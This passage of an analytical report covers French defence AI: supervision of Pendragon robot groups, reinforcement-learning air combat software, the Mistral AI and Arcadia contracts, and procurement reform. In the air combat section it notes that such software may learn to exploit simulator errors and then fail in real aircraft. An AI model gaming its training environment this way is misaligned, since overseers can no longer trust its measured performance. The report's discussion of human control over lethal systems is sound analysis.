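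Supervision is harder to judge because AMIAD's descriptions conflict. They say the AI "proposes" options, which would leave the choice to an officer, but also that it revises its tactical reasoning in real time while directing the machines, which would leave no time for an officer to approve each revision. Most likely, an officer chooses the opening plan and the software adapts it. The important design decision would then be how large a change must be to need the officer's approval. With five machines for each soldier and a constantly changing plan, requiring approval for every change would defeat the system's purpose, but soldiers could only observe if no changes needed approval.

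A person on the loop must also be able to interrupt the system. A group has one advantage over a lone drone that loses its radio link, because any machine still in contact might relay an order to the others. But if only half the machines receive an order to stop, the others may carry on with a plan that depended on them. Even when all the machines receive it, stopping in open ground may be the worst thing to do. The commander needs separate orders to cease fire, hold position and withdraw, and the trials need to show that each one works under jamming.

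The ministry has said little publicly about all this. Beyond the general French rule, it says that Pendragon's machines support the commander in decisions and in action. It did not tell the senators or the press which critical functions it will control, who approves a shot, or what the machines do when they lose contact. It has good reason to keep the response to lost contact secret, because an enemy could exploit it. But whether a person authorises each use of lethal force is a policy question, which the ministry could answer without helping an enemy jam the machines. It may not have decided yet, since the Future Combat Command is still writing the doctrine.

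### After 2027

Le Gleut and colleagues support Pendragon but consider it too small for the change that French forces need. They point out that Ukraine uses nearly 15,000 drones a day, or about 75 every seven minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because Pendragon is an experiment to find out what works before the army buys in quantity.

The senators' other, stronger criticism, based on their hearings, is that nobody has settled how a larger deployment would work after 2027. The current experiments do have secure funding, and the updated military programming law provides for first robotic capabilities by 2030. The senators find this modest and note that the law has no clear goal for 2035. Some deputies filed an amendment at the Assemblée nationale to name robotic combat systems among the law's priorities, although the law's table of planned equipment already mentioned Pendragon.

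The senators suggest turning Pendragon into a "programme à effet majeur", the ministry's category for major armament programmes. This would give it a firmer place in the budget and give industry a reason to invest. But the same senators consider this category poorly suited to technology that changes within months, and cite Patroller as one example. A major programme would probably bring in the DGA's usual procedures and a more detailed specification, which could take away the freedom that makes Pendragon unusual. To avoid this, the ministry would have to fund the unit for many years while leaving AMIAD free to change its robots and software every few months.

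The senators also want a separate programme of at least one billion euros to combine robots, AI, communications and command software in one system. European money may help, as the EU is to subsidise ERCUL, a French project on robotic land combat. AMIAD has begun to open Pendragon to foreign partners and hopes that allies will adopt some of the technical standards the project produces.

### Autonomous air combat

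AMIAD has a smaller role in the air. In the reinforcement learning work that Rondepierre described in 2025, engineers reward software in a simulator for results such as getting behind an opponent, and the software gradually makes more use of the manoeuvres that earned rewards. The engineers don't specify which manoeuvres to use, so the software may find some that no pilot would try.

Air combat software raises the same problem of unfamiliar tactics as Pendragon. The air is easier to simulate than the ground, though, because it has fewer obstacles and civilians, and because engineers understand the physics of flight well. The main danger is that the software learns to exploit an error in the simulator and then fails in a real aircraft. Air combat also moves so fast that a person has very little time to step in.

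In 2025 AMIAD signed a research agreement with Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, but the combat drone programme stayed with the DGA. The original 2024–2030 programming law gave the programme 1.3 billion euros, but a lack of money has since delayed it. The stealth drone may reuse technology from Neuron, an earlier Dassault demonstrator. Le Gleut and colleagues also want France to start work immediately on cheaper drones that would fly alongside piloted aircraft, as the United States is doing.

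AMIAD can replace a robot in Pendragon that does not work well with the others, but it cannot replace a combat aircraft so freely. Even if its air combat software learns to win in the simulator, AMIAD will have to wait for an aircraft that can carry the software.

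## Buying models, computers and command software

AMIAD does not try to build everything it needs, and it cannot build an aircraft to carry its air combat software. Rondepierre says he has three options, which are to build something ("faire"), have it built ("faire faire") or build it with a partner ("faire avec").

He starts from what companies can offer, and AMIAD has reason to do the work itself only if the offer is not good enough, too expensive or too late. A partnership suits projects where the company has the skill but the ministry holds the secret data.

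This test doesn't cover what happens after the purchase, when the ministry may want to change the product or leave the supplier. Rondepierre treated that as a separate problem. He admitted to the Assemblée nationale that the ministry still had to rely on technologies controlled by foreign private companies. He wants AMIAD to be able to manage on its own if, for example, developers stop publishing the open-source models it uses.

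### Mistral AI

AMIAD's main partner is Mistral AI, which makes large language models. They signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2025 at the opening of AMIAD's research centre in Palaiseau, according to ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI*. A few weeks earlier, Rondepierre had told the deputies that AMIAD chose Mistral AI for its French roots and international reputation. In return for its know-how, he said, the company could tell other customers that the armed forces trust it, and it would get to work on unusual material such as satellite and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than the eye can see. He did not want to turn it into a defence company, because that would distract it from its original business.

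The test of quality, price and date does not require a supplier to be French. An American laboratory might well win on quality alone, so in practice the ministry must also be able to trust the supplier's government.

The memorandum led to a three-year framework agreement with Mistral AI, which the ministry awarded on 16 December 2025. The agreement sets common terms so that each service does not have to negotiate its own. The armed forces and all the ministry's directorates and services can use it, as can some public bodies under the ministry's supervision, such as the atomic energy commission and the aerospace research office ONERA. The models run on French infrastructure, which keeps the data under the ministry's control and should make a sudden cut-off less likely, though the ministry still needs Mistral AI for new versions.

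Thierry reports that by October 2026 the ministry was using the company's models to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run parts of Pendragon. These uses cover all three of AMIAD's classes, and the consequences of a mistake differ a lot between them. A lawyer can correct a bad clause before anyone signs it, and a naval officer can reject a plan, but in Pendragon there may be only seconds to notice a mistake.

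Mistral AI is also one of the companies behind Arcadia, the planned command system. The ministry is therefore reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers partly by depending more on a single French one. That is probably a good trade, since the company is subject to French law and the ministry is an important customer. But a French supplier can also raise its prices or fall behind its competitors. The framework expires around the end of 2028, when Rondepierre's test ought to apply again. By then many services will have organised their work around these models, which will make it harder to choose another.

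### Asgard and the Nvidia problem

AMIAD needs its own computers because it cannot send secret data to a commercial cloud. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the French telecoms group Orange supplied the Asgard supercomputer in September 2025, slightly ahead of the end-of-year target. Engineers can use it to train, evaluate and deploy models with data classified up to "Secret Spécial France", a level that excludes foreigners, including allies. For example, AMIAD could use Asgard to train software for the navy that recognises submarines by their sound, since the most useful recordings are likely to be secret.

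Pailloux told the deputies in April 2026 that France had the largest sovereign computer in Europe able to train models on secret data (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 56*, 2026). Le Gleut and colleagues say only that it is among the most powerful in the ministry. The computer was needed, since Rondepierre had said in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defence would tie up the entire machine he had at the time.

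"Sovereign" accurately describes the machine's data and users, but is much less accurate for its hardware. Rondepierre told the deputies that Nvidia, an American company, has a near-monopoly on graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, and that the ministry has to buy from it through its partners. He said the problem was far beyond his remit and that the finance ministry and the president's office were discussing it. If a French or European alternative appeared, AMIAD would still have to work out how to use it, because AI software is closely tied to the chips it runs on.

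The American government would find it hard to access a classified computer on French soil, but it could restrict the sale of the next generation of chips. Rondepierre expects the current computer to be obsolete within a few years, so France will face this risk every time it replaces its equipment.

Asked by a deputy about American-controlled components in French satellites, Pailloux described a general approach to such dependencies. He said France cannot make everything itself, so the DGA assesses the risk of each part and brings production back to France where it can. Under that approach, France accepts the risk of depending on Nvidia because it has no real alternative.

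### Arcadia, the French answer to Maven

Modern armies have many sensors and weapons, but information often moves slowly between them. A drone operator reports a target to a headquarters, which checks it, looks for a unit within range and passes on an order. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain. Arcadia is supposed to help replace it with a network, or "kill web", in which sensors, information systems, commanders and weapons exchange data in real time. If a drone finds a missile launcher, the software could immediately show a commander which aircraft, artillery or attack drones can reach it.

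Le Gleut and colleagues name Mistral AI, Thales, Safran.AI and Airbus as the developers of Arcadia. They compare it with Maven, which the American company Palantir built for US forces, and also mention Ukraine's Delta system. The French defence staff is to be the main user. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports its chief's argument that control of data will be central to sovereignty and that France cannot leave it to China or the United States.

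France took Arcadia to a NATO interoperability exercise in Poland in June 2026. Euronews' *Manœuvres de l'OTAN* (2026) announced the test on 7 June, and The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026) reported on 15 June that the deployment was just beginning, so neither is evidence of how well it worked. An exercise of this kind mainly shows whether allied systems can exchange data, not whether they give commanders good advice. Much work seems to remain, since Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026) reports that the software was shown to the press on 29 September and will not enter service before the end of 2027.

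It is also unclear who will build the final version. The senators described a consortium at work, but by October Thales was competing for the Arcadia contracts with Systematic, a Danish company, and ChapsVision, a French one. La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) reports that the programme is worth billions of euros and that the armed forces want to open it to more companies. Ruitenberg's *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software* (2026) reports that Thales was also in "quite advanced" talks with several NATO countries about its own AI command software.

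La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reported on 14 October that Arcadia had so far failed to get an EU subsidy because it was too French. Le Gleut and colleagues had expected in July that it would receive one. The successful projects each brought together about ten companies from several countries. Pailloux had told the deputies in April that France was not very good at developing projects with its European partners, and that he was setting up a team of about fifteen people to work on this. He also said that 90% of French equipment spending stays in France and that partners quite reasonably ask what they would get to make.

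This is awkward for France, which presents the system as an alternative to American software. Other European governments may see little difference between depending on Palantir and depending on France unless their own companies have a share in the work.

### The school in Minab

Le Gleut and colleagues use an American strike to show what bad data can do in a system like Maven. The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children and that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

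Maven's part in the campaign is therefore fairly clear, but its part in this strike is not. US officials quoted in the press blamed ignored warnings, old intelligence and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery"). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..."). The senators attribute the claim about targeting errors to "several sources" and do not assign responsibility.

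Old data can cause a disaster even when the software works correctly. If a database still listed a building as a barracks years after it had become a school, software that ranked targets flawlessly would still put the building on the target list, and an officer who checked it against the same database would confirm the mistake. To catch the mistake, the officer needs a recent image or some other independent source, and enough time to look at it.

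French ownership of the code would not prevent this. Arcadia will depend on the ministry's data, and the senators found that the forces still often treat data as a by-product. Drone pilot courses, for instance, generate large amounts of flight data and images every day, and staff often erase them afterwards. The senators want operators to send such data back systematically, with notes on the context. For a command system, the date of each item would be among the most important notes.

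### From Chiva to Pailloux

The DGA was already trying to buy faster under Chiva. At a hearing on 22 October 2025, weeks before he left, he argued that France must accept buying finished products from its partners when they are better and available sooner (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2025)). He had begun reviews with the large contractors to help them with their business plans and push them to produce faster. He also wanted companies to risk more of their own money, and the DGA shared some of that risk through subsidies, such as those to five companies developing cheaper long-endurance drones.

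Chiva also reported that since January 2025 the ministry has been able to use a lighter procedure for certain defence contracts worth up to 300,000 euros, instead of 100,000. It can buy innovative products up to that amount without advertising or competition. Le Gleut and colleagues want to raise the ceiling to the European level of 443,000 euros for supplies and services. Either sum would pay for a trial of a start-up's software, but not for much more.

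Pailloux has kept most of this and is tougher on industry. He told the deputies in April that the companies were doing well, and that he had set up a "cost killing" unit to make sure the DGA pays a fair price. Most of the DGA's investment goes into contracts with no competition, such as those for nuclear submarines. He is willing to simplify the cost checks in exchange for more direct access to the companies' data.

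Pailloux's main answer to slow buying is the joint centre, or "centre référent", which brings companies together with the forces and the DGA. His example was drones that intercept the Iranian Shahed, a cheap attack drone that French forces were shooting down in the Gulf with much more expensive missiles. Many companies said they had a solution, so the DGA invited them to prove it at its test centres. They tested by day, modified the drones at night and tried again the next morning. To win an order, each interceptor had to succeed 20 to 30% of the time and be safe to handle. DGA engineers ended up designing the safe explosive mounting. After a few weeks, Pailloux expected to supply the first drones within days.

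At a success rate of 25%, the forces would need about eight interceptors for a 90% chance of stopping one Shahed, assuming each attempt is independent. That rate can be acceptable when interceptors are cheap and there is time to launch several. It would be reckless to accept it for software that decides whether a vehicle is military, because a wrong answer may kill somebody. The joint centres are a good way to improve AI quickly, but the required success rate has to depend on what the software does.

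### Opening weapons to other companies' AI

Pailloux's other large reform concerns the software inside weapons. He described frigates, fighters and tanks as real computers, which the state must be able to modify, connect and equip with new sensors without another long contract with the manufacturer each time. It must also be able to extract their data. The DGA must therefore impose digital standards on manufacturers, which he said it had not done for a very long time.

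On 2 November 2026, La Lettre reported a revision of contract clauses through which the DGA wants to require open architectures, meaning systems with documented connections that other companies' software can use. For example, if an armoured vehicle with a camera has a closed system, a start-up with better recognition software needs the vehicle's manufacturer to install it, and the manufacturer can largely dictate the price and date. With an open system, the DGA could have the start-up's software or AMIAD's own installed, and replace it when something better became available.

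Rondepierre had asked for much the same in January 2025, when he said the ministry must change how it sets requirements and buys if small companies' algorithms are to go into submarines and aircraft.

New clauses apply most easily to new contracts, but many of the weapons the forces will use in 2030 are already in service or on order. Nor will the clauses fully settle who is responsible if a start-up's software makes a contractor's missile miss. The contractor will not want to guarantee code it did not write, and the start-up may be too small to pay for the damage. The DGA will probably have to take on more of that risk and do more of the testing itself.

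### AI as an essential security interest

On 19 June 2026, Vautrin designated defence AI an essential security interest to speed up buying. The ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) explains that ordinary public purchasing often cannot combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. The designation gives access to exceptional procedures that European law allows. Vautrin said it would cut some delays from months to weeks and help start-ups in particular. AMIAD has to put it into practice.

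The announcement does not name a legal provision, but the obvious one is the EU exemption for arms purchases, Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A ministry can use it to negotiate directly with a company it trusts instead of inviting bids from across the EU. The EU's Court of Justice interprets the article narrowly and expects a state to show why the exemption is necessary, so a minister's designation strengthens the case for a contract but does not settle it. The article also forbids measures that distort competition for products not intended for specifically military purposes.

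That last condition matters for AI because many of the best models are civilian products. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. Targeting software in a drone clearly qualifies, and Arcadia probably does. A language model that helps a buyer draft a contract does not appear to, even if the same company supplies it. Vautrin's list of benefits was broader and included cybersecurity, intelligence and the preparation of forces. AMIAD's contracts will be more open to challenge the further it goes beyond weapons.

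Faster procedures may also favour companies the ministry already knows. A start-up can get a direct contract only if someone at AMIAD or the DGA has heard of it, whereas companies unknown to either agency can answer a public call for bids.

### What companies object to

At the April 2026 hearing, several deputies passed on complaints from companies. Geneviève Darrieussecq said that companies find the DGA rigid and slow to decide, and that it has trouble dealing with start-ups. Small companies hear about rising budgets but are not getting the orders. Michel Criaud described companies that had paid for every clearance and certification the ministry required, then waited with no idea when a contract might come.

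Pailloux told the Assemblée nationale that the DGA is demanding so that submarines, aircraft carriers and the Rafale work. He said it is also sometimes not convinced by what a company proposes. But he accepted that procedures for large orders are slow, and said the joint centres were meant to fix this for technology that can move quickly. He acknowledged that most of the money passes through nine large contractors. The DGA surveys them every year on how they treat their subcontractors, including how promptly they pay.

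GICAT, the trade body for land defence manufacturers, calls for shared principles for integrating AI into equipment, along with state and industry databases to make up for the shortage of real data (Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*). Pailloux talks of imposing standards. Both want parts that fit together but may disagree about who writes the rules. The DGA has good reason to insist on the final say, because a manufacturer that controls the connections can keep competitors out. The DGA would still be wise to let the engineers who build the vehicles comment first, since a standard that ignores the limits on power and cooling would be useless.

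Funding for growth is the weakest part of the DGA's answer. Pailloux said that many small companies get a first grant from the Defence Innovation Agency but then no order, and that a special programme now helps them expand. This year it supported seventeen companies with 18 million euros, an average of just over one million each. That could fund a small software team for about a year, but the company would still need orders.
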